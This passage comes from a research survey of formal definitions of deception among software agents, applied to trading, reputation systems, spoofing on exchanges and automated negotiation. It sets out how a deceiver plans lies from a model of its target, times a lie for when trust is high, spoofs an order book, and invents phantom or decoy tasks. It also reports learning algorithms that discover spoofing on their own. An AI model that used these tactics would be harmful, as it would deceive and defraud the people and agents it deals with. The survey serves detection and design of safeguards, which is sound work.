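$$B_a(\mathit{O\text{-}LIE}_{ab}(\lambda,\varphi) \supset B_b\varphi) \wedge B_a(\mathit{O\text{-}BS}_{ab}(\sigma,\varphi) \supset B_b\varphi) \supset \neg\mathit{O\text{-}LIE}_{ab}(\lambda,\varphi)$$

If $a$ believes that lying and bullshitting would both work, it does not lie. Taken literally, though, this formula adds no restriction, because in BIC an agent can never tell a lie it is sure will work, whether or not it has a milder option. By definition, an agent that lies with the objective $\varphi$ does not believe that the hearer believes $\varphi$. It also knows that it is telling the lie, so if it believed that the lie works, it would have to believe that the hearer already believes $\varphi$, which contradicts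 the definition. The definition of a half-truth also fails to distinguish the hearer's beliefs before the statement from those after it.

The maxim of preferring bullshit to lies is an odd rule for a seller's agent. An agent that has read the file can no longer bullshit about it, so an agent that follows the maxim has a motive not to read it. In the invented market, that ignorance makes the agent less useful to the buyer, because a fine can make a seller tell the truth only if the seller knows it.

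Sakama and colleagues use the ranking to infer how much trust an agent deserves after it is caught being dishonest. If agents follow the maxims, the worst kind of dishonesty an agent is willing to use sums up its morality. A lawyer might tell half-truths and withhold information that would hurt the client, but never bullshit or lie. An agent that lies must also be willing to use every milder kind of dishonesty, so one caught lying "cannot be trusted at all anymore". An agent caught in a half-truth has shown no willingness to do anything worse, so others can perhaps still trust it not to lie.

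The word "perhaps" matters because an agent's use of a half-truth shows only that a half-truth was enough on that occasion. The seller's agent that reported the January service was able to mislead with a true statement. It may have no such statement for its next machine, and the buyer's agent cannot tell from that record whether it would then lie or keep quiet. Sakama and colleagues make the inference only if trust is the default attitude, so most of the remaining trust comes from that default and not from the ranking.

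The verdict on liars seems too harsh. A seller's agent that lies only when nothing milder works has no reason to lie about its delivery address. A proven liar's claims were also the most reliable in the invented market when a suitable fine was in place.

A more serious objection is that an adversary need not follow the ordering. Sakama and colleagues say that the maxims help agents to reason about one another if those agents have implemented them, but nobody can check that in an open system. A con man who knew the ranking could let buyers catch him in a few harmless half-truths, gain the trust given to an agent that "does not lie", and then tell one lie that costs a buyer a lot of money. If a program's owner ignores the moral reasons for preferring milder dishonesty, only the risk of detection and punishment gives the program a reason to follow the ordering. Where a platform punishes lies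 more heavily than half-truths, even a selfish agent has that reason, and the buyer's agent can draw the inference with some confidence. It can't do so where the platform punishes all false impressions equally or not at all.

### Lying witnesses

Often the buyer's agent has no past dealings with a seller and has to ask others, who may lie too. Some reputation systems weigh each testimony by the witness's own reputation, but a dealer who always delivers on time may still lie about a competitor. Leturc and Bonnet point to several works that separate a witness's honesty from its reliability.

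Bin Yu and Munindar Singh, who had earlier objected to Arcol's sincerity assumption, built a system for this problem and described it in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management* (2003). An agent that knows nothing about a seller asks its neighbours, who either report their own experience or refer it to another agent. Witnesses report only what they have observed themselves, so that one bad experience is not counted several times.

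A testimony consists of three numbers that add up to 1: the weight of evidence that the seller is trustworthy, the weight of evidence that it is not, and the remainder, which stands for uncertainty. For example, a witness with mostly good experiences might send 0.8, 0 and 0.2.

Yu and Singh model three ways to lie. If $x$ is the rating between 0 and 1 that the witness really recorded, and $\alpha$ is a coefficient of exaggeration, the witness reports the following:

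| Type of witness | Reported rating | Report when $x = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | $x$ | 0.9 |
| Complementary | $1 - x$ | 0.1 |
| Exaggerates upwards | $\alpha + x - \alpha x$ | 0.91 |
| Exaggerates downwards | $x - \alpha x/(1-\alpha)$ | 0.8 |

The agent that asks for testimony gives each witness a weight $w$, which starts at 1. It multiplies the evidence on both sides by $w$ and moves the rest to uncertainty. With a weight of 0.2, the testimony above shrinks to 0.16, 0 and 0.84. After dealing with the seller itself, the agent compares its own rating $\rho$ with the probability of trustworthiness that it derives from the witness's testimony, and updates the weight:

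$$w \leftarrow w\,\big(1 - (1-\beta)\,|\mathit{prob} - \rho|\big)$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a witness whose testimony was 0.1 loses 40% of its weight if the agent's own rating is 0.9, while a witness whose testimony differed from the agent's rating by 0.01 loses 0.5%.

To test the method, Yu and Singh simulated 100 agents. Ten gave complementary ratings, ten exaggerated upwards, ten exaggerated downwards, and the other seventy were honest. Ten randomly chosen agents then assessed all the others, following chains of up to six referrals.

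At first, the agents' predictions missed the true rating by about 0.31 on average. The error fell to about 0.17 after 5,000 rounds and below 0.05 after 8,000. By round 5,000, the complementary witnesses had an average weight of about 0.2, while the weights of honest witnesses had hardly changed. Asking more witnesses helped much less than learning which ones to discount. At 5,000 rounds, going from one witness to six reduced the error only from 0.20 to 0.17.

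When an agent weights a witness, it can observe only the gap between the witness's testimony and the agent's own experience. Yu and Singh's models of lying refer to what the witness recorded, but only the simulation has access to that record. If a seller treats large customers well and small ones badly, an honest large customer may report 0.9 to a small one that then has an experience worth 0.1. The large customer then loses exactly as much weight as a liar would. The factor in the update is also never greater than 1, so a witness cannot regain lost weight.

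The system therefore detects unreliable testimony, whatever the cause. This may be enough for choosing a seller, but it wastes information. A complementary witness lies in a consistent way, so a buyer's agent that recognised the pattern could recover the true rating by subtracting each report from 1. It could also correct the exaggerators' reports once it had estimated $\alpha$. The weighting instead gives the worst liars almost no influence, although in the simulation they knew as much as the honest witnesses.

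All the simulated witnesses lied in the same way every time. Yu and Singh expect the method to cope with witnesses that lie only to some agents or only with a certain probability, but they tested neither case. If a witness were honest about a hundred small sellers and lied about one large one, the method would give that lie almost full weight.

### Programs that plan a deception

A strategic liar of this sort chooses when to lie, and the buyer's agent needs some idea of how it chooses in order to anticipate it. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe such a liar's reasoning step by step and implement it in an agent-oriented programming language, in which programmers specify an agent's beliefs, goals and plans directly. They define deception as the intention to make another agent believe something that the deceiver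 believes is false, in order to achieve a further goal. In this report's terms, that is attempted deception, and they treat success separately.

Their deceiver works with a theory of mind, meaning a set of beliefs about what its target believes. Applied to the used machine, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The buyer's agent asks whether there was a service. The seller's agent wants it to conclude that the machine is worth the asking price, which the seller's agent believes to be false.
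2. The seller's agent picks a possible answer, such as "there was a service", and supposes that the buyer's agent accepts it.
3. It adds the answer to its model of the buyer's beliefs. If the model includes "a machine with a service is worth the asking price", the simulated buyer concludes that this one is.
4. If the conclusion is the one it wants, the seller's agent estimates its chance of success. Otherwise it tries another answer.
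5. It gives the deceptive answer if the estimate is high enough. If no answer passes, it does not attempt to deceive.

The estimate is how much the deceiver thinks the target trusts it, multiplied by the deceiver's confidence in its model of the target. A "reckless" deceiver goes ahead if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a "cautious" one only if it is at least 0.75. The targets also have thresholds. A "credulous" interrogator believes an answer if its trust in the speaker is at least 0.25, and a "sceptical" one if it is at least 0.75. Below its threshold, the interrogator believes the opposite of what it hears. (These labels are unrelated to van Ditmarsch's hearers, who differ in how they handle a conflict with earlier beliefs.)

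The procedure only makes sense if the seller's agent has a model of the buyer's agent. Sarkadi and colleagues argue that without one, any false conclusion the hearer drew would be an accident, because the speaker could not have worked out that the hearer would draw it. BIC requires less for a lie, since an agent can intend the hearer to believe something without any idea how the hearer will come to believe it.

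The cautious deceiver shows why good conduct is weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose it is 90% confident in its model of the buyer's agent. When it thinks the buyer's trust is 0.8, its estimate is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, and it does not try to deceive. When it thinks trust has reached 0.85, the estimate is 0.765, and it lies. A buyer's agent therefore brings on the deception if it raises its trust after each honest answer and lets the seller notice. The con man with the flour mill exploited a similar weakness, but he followed a fixed rhythm, while this program would wait until the moment was right.

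Believing the opposite of what a distrusted speaker says does not protect an agent either. A seller's agent that knows it has fallen below the threshold can truthfully say that there was no service, and the buyer's agent will conclude that there was one. The seller's agent would then be sincere by BIC's definition but would still have deceived the buyer's agent with a true statement.

Sarkadi and colleagues do not specify how an agent should compute its trust, its skill at reading trust or its confidence in its model, and their program takes these numbers as given. Their interrogator weighs an answer by its trust in the speaker but, unlike their deceiver, does not consider which answer would serve a deceiver's goal. A buyer's agent could use the deceiver's procedure by supposing that the seller wants the asking price and checking which answers would help get it. For the question about the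 service, it would find that a liar and an honest seller with a well-kept machine give the same answer. It would do better to ask a question for which the liar does not know which answer would help, such as which workshop did the work and on what day, and then check the answer with the workshop.

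## What do the definitions add in automated trading?

Exporters and importers who do not know each other have long tied payment to documents from third parties, which serve the same purpose as asking the workshop to confirm a seller's answer. Firozabadi, Tan and Lee wanted their definitions of deception to help rule out fraud in this kind of trade.

### Fraud in trade documents

According to Heidenreich, Firozabadi and his co-authors began with an account by Simmons, on which fraud is a lie that the victim believes, acts on, and loses money or property by. In their own version, fraud is a broken obligation together with deception about it. Suppose the used machine is abroad and the seller's agent $a$ ought to ship it. Let $h$ stand for "the machine is with the carrier". In their operators, fraud then looks roughly like this:

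$$O E_a h \;\wedge\; \neg E_a h \;\wedge\; B_a \neg E_a h \;\wedge\; E_a B_b E_a h$$

The formula describes a seller's agent that ought to hand over the machine, has not done so, believes that it has not, and causes the buyer's agent $b$ to believe that it has. Because the formula does not require a loss, it suits a check that has to work before the buyer pays. It excludes a seller's agent that ships late and admits it, and one that does not know its warehouse loaded the wrong crate.

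To apply the formula directly, an auditor would have to know what the seller's agent believes. Lee, Bons and Wagenaar, in *Pattern-directed Auditing of Inter-organisational Trade Procedures*, describe a program that gets around this. (Ronald Lee is also one of the three who defined fraud.) Their example is documentary credit, a procedure for buyers and sellers who do not fully trust each other. For the used machine it would run as follows:

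1. A contract called a letter of credit lists the documents that the seller has to present.
2. The seller hands the machine to a carrier, which issues a bill of lading. An inspection agency issues a certificate of origin.
3. The seller presents the documents to its bank, which pays if they are correct.
4. That bank forwards them to the buyer's bank and recovers its money.
5. The buyer's bank gives them to the buyer in exchange for the price.
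6. The buyer claims the machine at the port by showing the bill of lading.

The program checks a procedure like this before anyone uses it. A designer first draws the parties' tasks and the documents they exchange as a Petri net, a diagram that shows what must be in place before each step can happen. The program then checks the diagram against rules that Lee and his co-authors adapted from internal auditing, and it issues a warning for each violation. One rule applies when one party's task triggers another's, such as a shipment that triggers a payment. If the paying party cannot witness the shipment, someone other than the shipper must issue a document confirming it, and the paying party must receive and check that document. Other conditions require that the companies have no connection with each other.

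In one test, the seller issued a delivery order itself instead of obtaining a bill of lading. The order showed that the seller had told the carrier to transport the goods, but it did not entitle the buyer to claim them, and somebody else collected them. The program warned that there was no proper document for the transfer of property. In another test, the seller forged both the bill of lading and the certificate of origin. This was possible because the parties sent them by fax. The right documents appeared in the diagram, so the warning came from separate rules about message security.

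The program does not use the definition of fraud. It finds steps at which a seller could break its obligation and still convince the buyer, and it would give the same warning if every seller were honest. This is right for a check on procedures, because the buyer wants to close the gap whoever the seller is. Later work kept the part of the definition about obligations. *A Formal Analysis of Auditing Principles for Electronic Trade Procedures* (Bons, Dignum and colleagues, 2000) studied exchanges of documents that verify whether each party has done its part. Bons, Lee and Nguyen reduced a procedure to its basic obligations and permissions, then used model checking, an automatic search through everything a system could do, to find which controls the procedure needs.

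Documents can be false even when the procedure for handling them is sound. TT Club's *How fake documents can exploit gaps in trade finance* describes bills of lading for two shipments of scrap metal from Southampton, one to Vietnam and one to Egypt. Both bills named the same container. The banks became suspicious when they compared the numbers, and neither shipment turned out to have any cargo. The banks could tell that something was wrong without knowing who had lied, because one container cannot be on its way to both countries. They would need to know who had lied only to decide whom to deal with again.

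### Deception as a rule of inference

In *Trust and deception in multi-agent trading systems*, Finnie, Sun and Barker (2005) tried to describe how a dishonest trader reasons. They propose a market in which some agents, such as those that search, take orders and handle payments, are neutral, but buyers, sellers, auctioneers, brokers and the agents that bargain for them may deceive. In an honest market, when a seller offers goods at a known price ($G$), a buyer's agent can rely on the rule $G \to D$ to infer that the goods are available for delivery ($D$).

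Finnie and his co-authors then add rules "with trick", in which the conclusion is the opposite of what the premises would normally suggest. They give four ways for a seller's agent to mislead a buyer's agent:

| What happens | Premises | Conclusion | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller offers goods that it cannot deliver | $G$, $G \to D$ | $\neg D$ | Delaying a competitor's production |
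| The seller has the goods but does not offer them | $\neg G$, $G \to D$ | $D$ | Keeping scarce stock for another buyer |
| The goods are missing and the seller offers them anyway | $\neg D$, $G \to D$ | $G$ | Gaining time until new stock arrives |
| The goods are there, but not at that price | $D$, $G \to D$ | $\neg G$ | Drawing the buyer into a purchase |

Some of the table's four rows describe the same kind of deception. Two rows represent an offer without goods as $G \wedge \neg D$, and Finnie and colleagues acknowledge that these differ only in whether one starts from the offer or from the empty warehouse. The other two rows represent goods without an offer as $\neg G \wedge D$. The bait in the last row also needs a buyer who has been led to expect the lower price, but the formula doesn't include that expectation.

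A more serious problem is that the rules leave out both agents' beliefs. The buyer's agent believes $G \to D$, while the seller's agent knows that it is false in this case. A seller's agent that instead reasoned from $G$ and $G \to D$ to $\neg D$ would contradict itself. Belief operators make it possible to classify an offer of missing goods as a lie, bullshit or an honest mistake, depending on what the seller's agent believes about its warehouse. Keeping stock for a regular customer is deceptive only if the seller's agent wants the buyer's agent to think that there is no stock.

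Finnie and colleagues ran no experiments and left detection to future work. Their list still gives a buyer's agent useful questions to ask, and it includes the reverse risk, that the buyer takes the goods and does not pay. But the agent would need BIC's definitions, or something like them, to tell which of these events are dishonest.

### How spoofing works

In the trades discussed so far, somebody described goods, but on a financial exchange agents can mislead one another with orders alone. A limit order is an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity at a given price or better. Orders that nobody has yet accepted wait in the order book, which every trader can read. Orders with the best price have priority, and among orders at the same price, the earliest comes first. A trader can cancel an order any time before somebody accepts it.

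Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone fills them. Take an invented order book for one company's shares:

| Price | Shares that traders want to buy | Shares that traders offer to sell |
|---|---|---|
| €10.03 | | 400 |
| €10.02 | | 300 |
| €9.98 | 300 | |
| €9.97 | 400 | |

The spoofer $a$ wants to sell 100 shares for more than the €9.98 it could get now, then buy them back for less.

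1. It offers 100 shares at €10.01. This order is genuine, and it is now the cheapest offer in the book.
2. It places a bid for 3,000 shares at €9.97. Anyone selling would first meet the 300 shares wanted at €9.98 and the 400 that were already waiting at €9.97.
3. The book now shows bids for 3,700 shares against offers of 800. Another agent, $b$, predicts prices by comparing the two sides. It expects a rise and buys the spoofer's 100 shares at €10.01.
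4. The spoofer cancels the bid for 3,000.
5. It then does the reverse, with a genuine bid for 100 shares at €9.99 and an offer of 3,000 at €10.03. An agent that reads the book expects a fall and sells it 100 shares at €9.99. The spoofer cancels the large offer.

The spoofer has made €2 before fees and owns as many shares as when it began. A program can repeat this thousands of times a day. The large orders carry some risk, because they are binding until the spoofer cancels them. If somebody had sold 1,000 shares during step 3, the spoofer would have had to buy 300 of them.

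*How Many Orders Does a Spoofer Need?* (2020) found that a spoofer in an artificial market could profit when its false orders outnumbered those already waiting in the book. Spoofing on that scale also made prices more volatile and the market less efficient.

### Which definitions cover a spoof

Let $n$ be "somebody wants to buy 3,000 shares at €9.97". The spoofer believes that $n$ is false and intends $b$ to believe $n$, as a liar would. But the spoofer is not lying on the philosophers' definition, because that definition requires a statement, and a bid is an offer to trade, not a statement about what the bidder wants.

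The bid is also not addressed to the trader the spoofer wants to mislead. It is addressed to anyone willing to sell, though the spoofer hopes no seller accepts it, and the target is another buyer watching the order book. Criminals who stage a telephone call for the FBI to overhear try to mislead an eavesdropper in the same way.

The formal definitions vary in how they treat this:

| Definition | Does it cover the spoof? |
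|---|---|
| Lie (Sakama and co-authors) | Only if the bid communicates $n$, and communicates it to $b$ |
| Half-truth (Sakama and co-authors) | Yes, if the bid communicates its own existence to $b$ |
| Deception (Firozabadi and co-authors) | Yes |
| Deception (O'Neill) | Yes |
| Deception (Meggle) | Only if placing an order counts as communicating with $b$ |
| Deception (Jones and Firozabadi) | Yes, if under the exchange's rules an order counts as a sign of a willing buyer |

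The formula $B_a \neg n \wedge E_a B_b n$, from Firozabadi, Tan and Lee, fits without adjustment. Their definition of attempted deception still applies if $b$ ignores the order book. In Jones and Firozabadi's definition, the order takes the place of the service certificate. A bid counts as evidence of demand because the exchange makes orders binding. On an anonymous exchange, though, $b$ knows only that somebody placed the order, so $a$ has to stand for "whoever placed it" in $b$'s beliefs.

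I think the half-truth describes the tactic best. The bid for 3,000 shares exists and the spoofer believes it does, but the spoofer expects $b$ to infer demand that does not exist. Sakama and his co-authors rank half-truths as the mildest kind of dishonesty, so a buyer's agent that used their ranking would treat a spoofer leniently. The ranking makes sense when hearers can ask follow-up questions, which traders cannot do with an order book.

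A definition that requires a false belief covers the spoof only if it is applied to the belief about demand. If enough agents expect the price to rise and buy, the price will rise and make that expectation true, but their belief about demand remains false throughout.

### Intent in the law

The American ban on spoofing uses none of these formulas. A 2010 law added the ban, 7 U.S.C. 6c(a)(5)(C), to the rules for exchanges that trade futures and other derivatives. It prohibits conduct that "is, is of the character of, or is commonly known to the trade as" spoofing, described in parentheses as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

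This wording requires only an order and an intention about that order. It doesn't mention a hearer or a false belief, and the tactic doesn't have to succeed, so prosecutors don't have to establish what $b$ believed. But the words in brackets would also seem to cover an agent that places a bid only to time the exchange's response and always planned to cancel it. No definition of deception covers that agent, because it isn't trying to make anyone believe anything.

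The leading case is *United States v. Coscia* (2017), in which a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the first criminal conviction under this provision. Michael Coscia had traded futures with two programs that placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other, then cancelled the large orders within a fraction of a second. He argued that his large orders were real because anyone could have accepted them before they were cancelled, and that other fast traders also cancel most of their orders.

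The court looked at how Coscia had wanted the programs to work. The programmer who wrote them testified that the large orders were meant as a decoy. The programs cancelled these orders after a set time, when someone began to fill one, or when the small order had traded in full. An agent that wants to buy has no reason to withdraw its bid when a seller starts to accept it. The trading record was also consistent with the use of a decoy. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones.

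The court also distinguished Coscia's orders from ordinary ones that traders may later cancel. A trader who places a fill-or-kill order, for example, hopes that somebody will fill it, although it lapses if nobody can do so at once. Coscia intended to cancel his orders from the start. Formally, $I_a$ applies to a trade in the first case and to the absence of a trade in Coscia's. The court inferred this difference from a program's specification and its results, without direct access to anyone's thoughts. Singh's objection that outsiders cannot verify an agent's beliefs is weaker when investigators can question the programmer.

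The exact wording also helped the prosecution when Coscia claimed that the prohibition was too vague to tell traders what it forbade. The court ruled that the definition in brackets gave fair notice. The jury had also convicted him of commodities fraud, which does require a scheme to deceive. The court held that his scheme was deceptive because he placed the large orders intending to cancel them, and they created a false impression of supply and demand.

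Canada's regulator of investment dealers issued guidance on spoofing and similar tactics in February 2013, which Heidenreich cites as evidence that dishonest trading agents were a concern. The guidance's title includes the phrase "manipulative and deceptive", and both terms fit spoofing because it moves a price by creating a false belief.

### Traders that learn from the order book

A spoof works only on agents that read the order book. Wang and Wellman's *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017) uses a simulated market to study how spoofing affects other traders. The traders value a security partly for private reasons and partly for a common underlying value, which changes over time and which they observe with errors. Some follow a strategy called zero intelligence, which ignores the order book. Others use heuristic belief learning, which uses recent orders and trades to estimate how likely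 an order at each price is to succeed, then chooses the price with the highest expected gain.

The simulated spoofer keeps a large buy order just below the best bid to influence the learning traders with little risk of buying. Wang and Wellman simulated the market with and without this spoofer. In each case, they let the other traders switch strategies until none could gain by switching.

Without a spoofer, learning from the order book was usually worthwhile, and many traders did it. When the spoofer entered, it pushed prices in the direction it wanted. After traders adjusted, fewer of them used the learning strategy, and the total gains from trade were smaller in most settings. But learning rarely disappeared, because many traders still found the order book useful enough to accept being misled now and then. The market therefore stayed open to manipulation.

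The learning traders treat every order as if somebody wanted it filled. They apply Arcol's sincerity assumption to orders instead of assertions, and they gain from it for the same reason, because most orders are sincere. The zero-intelligence traders cannot be deceived in this way, but they also learn nothing. A trader between these extremes would have to allow for bids with no real demand behind them. It would also need an estimate of how common such bids are, which no definition provides.

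Researchers have therefore tried to detect spoofing from the orders themselves. Earlier methods applied fixed thresholds to an order's features and to the sequence of a trader's actions, and one such study found that spoofing orders are placed far from the best price. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) instead trained a neural network on data from cryptocurrency exchanges to predict how new orders move the price, depending on their size and their distance from the best price. These predictions can be used to calculate a spoofer's expected profit from any given order. Over a few days in December 2024, 31% of large orders could have moved the price enough to make spoofing profitable.

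This figure is based on whether orders could mislead. The definition of spoofing depends on whether the trader meant to cancel the order, so the figure doesn't estimate how much spoofing took place. A pension fund that really wants 3,000 shares changes the order book exactly as the spoofer in the example does, and $b$ reacts in the same way. Regulators could still use the result to choose which orders to examine.

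Cancellations are some evidence of intent, but honest market makers, who constantly offer both to buy and to sell, cancel most of their orders when prices change. Spoofers can also imitate market makers. Wang and Wellman later trained one network to disguise a spoofer's orders as a market maker's and another to tell them apart. The disguised orders looked quite different from the original ones, so a detector that learns only from the appearance of known spoofs may miss new ones.

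### Spoofing that nobody intended

Coscia told a programmer what he wanted, but a firm can instead give a learning algorithm the goal of making money and let it find its own tactics. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) show mathematically when such an algorithm will learn to manipulate the order book. Their algorithm works for a market maker that places limit orders on both sides. It manipulates the book by placing and canceling orders in a particular sequence, though no single order is manipulative by itself. The result holds for learning algorithms in general.

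Spoofing helps the market maker in two ways. If it holds too many shares, false demand helps it sell some and return to the level it prefers. False orders also make its limit orders to buy and sell more likely to be filled, which earns it the difference between the two prices. The more willing the market maker is to bear the risk of holding shares, the more often its algorithm learns to spoof. Cartea and colleagues tested their conditions on Nasdaq data and found that the market was suitable for learning the tactic. When two market makers use such algorithms, the algorithms can learn to coordinate their spoofing.

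Suppose that one of these algorithms places the bid for 3,000 shares and $b$ buys. Definitions with $I_a B_b n$ apply only if the algorithm intends $b$ to believe something, and nothing in its design represents $b$'s beliefs. The definition of Jones and Firozabadi doesn't require this intention, only $\neg B_a n$, that $a$ does not believe $n$, which is trivially true of an algorithm without beliefs. It is also true of a simple market-making program that places a bid in earnest and withdraws it a second later because of news. If $b$ has meanwhile inferred a demand that no longer exists, the formula comes close to classifying this program as a deceiver too. A definition without intention therefore covers the learned spoof, but also a good deal of normal trading.

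American law has the opposite difficulty. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the prohibition, said in 2013 guidance that spoofing requires more than recklessness. A firm that never asked for the tactic and does not know about it lacks the intent. If the firm looks at the orders, understands how they make money and leaves the algorithm running, it intends the cancellations as much as Coscia did. This gives a firm a reason not to look, much like the seller's agent that avoids reading the file. In December 2024 the Commission's staff reminded firms that their existing duties apply whether or not they use AI, but this does not resolve the question of intent.

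The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 relies less on intent. It counts an order as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader shows that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. A learned spoof falls under this rule even if nobody intended to mislead. The rule resembles the definitions built on $E_a$, which also cover honest market makers, but it lets those market makers justify their orders afterwards.

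A firm can also try to train its trading agent not to use the tactic. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) addresses the problem of getting an agent to respect rules that can be illustrated with examples but not defined precisely enough to program. The experiment used a simulated market with 500 traders that bid more or less at random around a private valuation, 500 that traded whenever the price departed from their own valuation, and 10 fast traders that predicted prices from the order book. The researcher added an agent with a hand-written spoofing strategy and, for comparison, also ran it in an "honest" mode, without the manipulative orders.

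In the simulation, spoofing was profitable and harmed the traders that read the order book. The harm grew with the size of the false orders, up to a limit. Placing the orders three or eight price levels deep made no difference, but in the cryptocurrency data, distance from the best price mattered a great deal. Presumably the simulated traders, unlike real ones, give equal weight to orders at all these levels.

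The researcher used the hand-written agent's orders to train a program that recognises spoofing, then replaced the agent with one that learned by trial and error to maximise profit. The new agent discovered spoofing on its own. When the researcher reduced its reward for behaviour the program classified as spoofing, the agent learned to avoid the tactic and still made a profit, though a smaller one.

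The researcher relied on the definition of spoofing when preparing the examples, even though the procedure contains no formula for intention. The recogniser could learn from these examples because the researcher had written one agent to cancel its large orders and another to trade honestly, and so knew which examples were spoofing. Data from a real exchange have no such labels, so somebody has to decide which of the cancelled orders were spoofs before a program can learn from them. That person needs evidence of the kind used to convict Coscia and a definition of spoofing that includes intent.

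## What do the definitions add in automated negotiation?

A spoofer misleads other traders without saying anything. Negotiating agents, by contrast, tell each other what they have, want and will accept, and they can check little of what they are told.

### Letters that are hidden or invented

Some negotiations are about sharing out work. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) describes two agents that meet at a post office, each with letters to deliver. They can swap letters before setting out, and both must return to the post office at the end. Each agent tries to minimize the distance it travels, and the number of letters it carries doesn't matter. An agent's gain from a deal is the distance it would have travelled alone minus the distance it travels under the deal.

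Neither agent can see the other's letters, so they have to rely on what each declares. This allows three kinds of lie:

- An agent hides a task if it has a letter and does not declare it.
- A phantom task is a letter that does not exist and that the agent cannot produce.
- A decoy task is a letter that does not exist yet, but that the agent can write if someone asks for it.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume the agents settle on the deal with the highest product of their two gains, a standard solution in bargaining theory. Suppose each agent has one letter for a near address, 1 km from the post office, and another for a far address, 2 km away in a different direction. Alone, each would travel 2 + 4 = 6 km. If both are honest, one goes to each address, and chance decides who goes where. The agent that gets the near address gains 4 km and the other gains 2 km, so each gains 3 km on average.

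Now one agent hides its letter to the near address. It appears to need only the 4 km trip to the far one, which changes the products:

| Deal | Liar's apparent gain | Partner's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar goes near, partner goes far | 4 − 2 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 4 |
| Liar goes far, partner goes near | 4 − 4 = 0 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 0 |
| Partner delivers everything | 4 − 0 = 4 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 0 |

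The liar is now certain to get the near address, and it drops off its hidden letter while it is there. It travels 2 km and gains 4.

A phantom letter works just as well. The liar declares both real letters and an invented one for a house 3 km beyond the near address. The partner will not accept the 8 km round trip to that house because it can deliver its own letters in 6 km. The liar therefore gets that road, including the near address, and the partner gets the far address. The liar turns back after 1 km, and the partner never learns that the third letter did not exist.

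Both lies fail if the agents negotiate over a different kind of deal, in which a weighted coin decides who delivers everything. The agents choose the weights so that their declared gains are equal. If both are honest, the coin is fair and each still expects to gain 3 km. An agent that hides its near letter has to deliver everything only one time in three, but otherwise it must make a secret trip of 2 km. On average it travels 3.33 km and gains 2.67 km, less than if it had been honest. An agent that invents the distant letter has to deliver everything three times in four, and gains only 1.5 km. The rest of the time it has to hand over a letter that does not exist. It could avoid exposure by handing over a decoy, but it would still gain less than if it had been honest.

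Whether a lie can pay depends on how the costs of tasks combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three conditions on the cost $c$ of a set of tasks, each stricter than the one before:

- Costs are subadditive if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately: $c(X \cup Y) \le c(X) + c(Y)$.
- They are concave if extra tasks never add more to a large set than to a smaller set within it: $c(Y \cup Z) - c(Y) \le c(X \cup Z) - c(X)$ whenever $X \subseteq Y$.
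- They are modular if two sets together cost the sum of their separate costs, minus the cost of any tasks they share: $c(X \cup Y) = c(X) + c(Y) - c(X \cap Y)$.

The table shows which lies can pay for one of two agents:

| Costs | Example | Fixed division of tasks | Coin decides who does everything | Coin decides who does which share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Letters on any street map | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Decoy | Hidden, decoy |
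| Concave | Letters on a map without loops | Hidden, phantom, decoy | None | Hidden |
| Modular | Faxes with a fixed charge per destination | Hidden | None | Hidden |

In the top row, an agent benefits from claiming a phantom letter under the two coin-toss deals unless it faces a severe enough penalty when its partner asks for the letter.

A decoy can benefit a liar on maps with loops because it may be on the liar's own route but not on the best route for all the letters. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, one agent would travel 6 km to deliver its own letters, its partner would travel 4 km to deliver its own, and either would travel 7 km to deliver them all. The first agent invents a letter for a house that it would pass anyway. Its own route is still 6 km, but the combined route now appears to be 9 km. Its expected gain rises from 1.5 km to 1.72 km, while its partner's falls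 from 1.5 km to 0.5 km. Even without knowing its partner's letters, an agent that knows its own route is longer than its partner's can always construct a decoy that may help it and can never hurt it.

In BIC, phantom and decoy letters are both lies. Hiding a letter is withholding information, unless the agent also claims that its list is complete, which would be a lie. These definitions don't indicate that a decoy is harder to expose than a phantom, or that either could benefit the agent on one map and not on another.

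The results in the table also do not depend on what the agents believe. An honest agent that overlooks a letter at the bottom of its sack gets the same deal as one that hides it. The definitions matter for the penalty, because an agent may be unable to produce a declared letter only because it has lost it. The survey *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments* (Kraus, 2001) describes a similar arrangement for data servers that negotiate over where to store files. The servers first report private information to each other, and the group punishes any server it catches lying. If the group punishes every false report in the same way, it also punishes servers with faulty records.

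### Negotiators with a list of lies

The postal agents lie about a list of tasks, but an agent lying about goods has to work out which false claim would help it close a deal. *A Logical Formulation for Negotiation Among Dishonest Agents* (Sakama, Son and Pontelli, 2011) builds this reasoning into a negotiator's knowledge base. An ordinary knowledge base in the framework contains rules, such as "students get the low price", and hypotheses the agent may adopt, such as "this customer is a student". A belief set is a consistent set of conclusions the agent can reach by adding some of the hypotheses to the rules.

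The researchers then add two lists of what they call disinformation to the knowledge base. The list of lies contains statements whose negation is in every belief set. The list of bullshit contains statements where neither the statement nor its negation is in any belief set. The agent can treat items from both lists as hypotheses. Any rule that contradicts a lie becomes optional, since the agent could not otherwise use the lie without contradicting itself. The agent prefers ordinary rules and hypotheses to bullshit, and bullshit to lies.

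A proposal has three parts: what the agent wants, what it assumes about the other side, and what it reveals about its own position. A belief set supports the proposal. The proposal is "deceptive" if that belief set uses a lie, "unreliable" if it uses bullshit, and "honest" if it uses neither.

In the paper's example, a customer wants a good camera by a certain maker at a discount. The seller has one by that maker and says its quality is good without knowing whether it is, which is bullshit. It offers a student discount, but the customer is not a student. The seller then offers another maker's camera, which it knows is poor, and says it is good, which is a lie. The customer finds the price too high for that brand. The seller offers its lowest price to anyone who joins its mailing list, and the customer agrees to join without wanting to.

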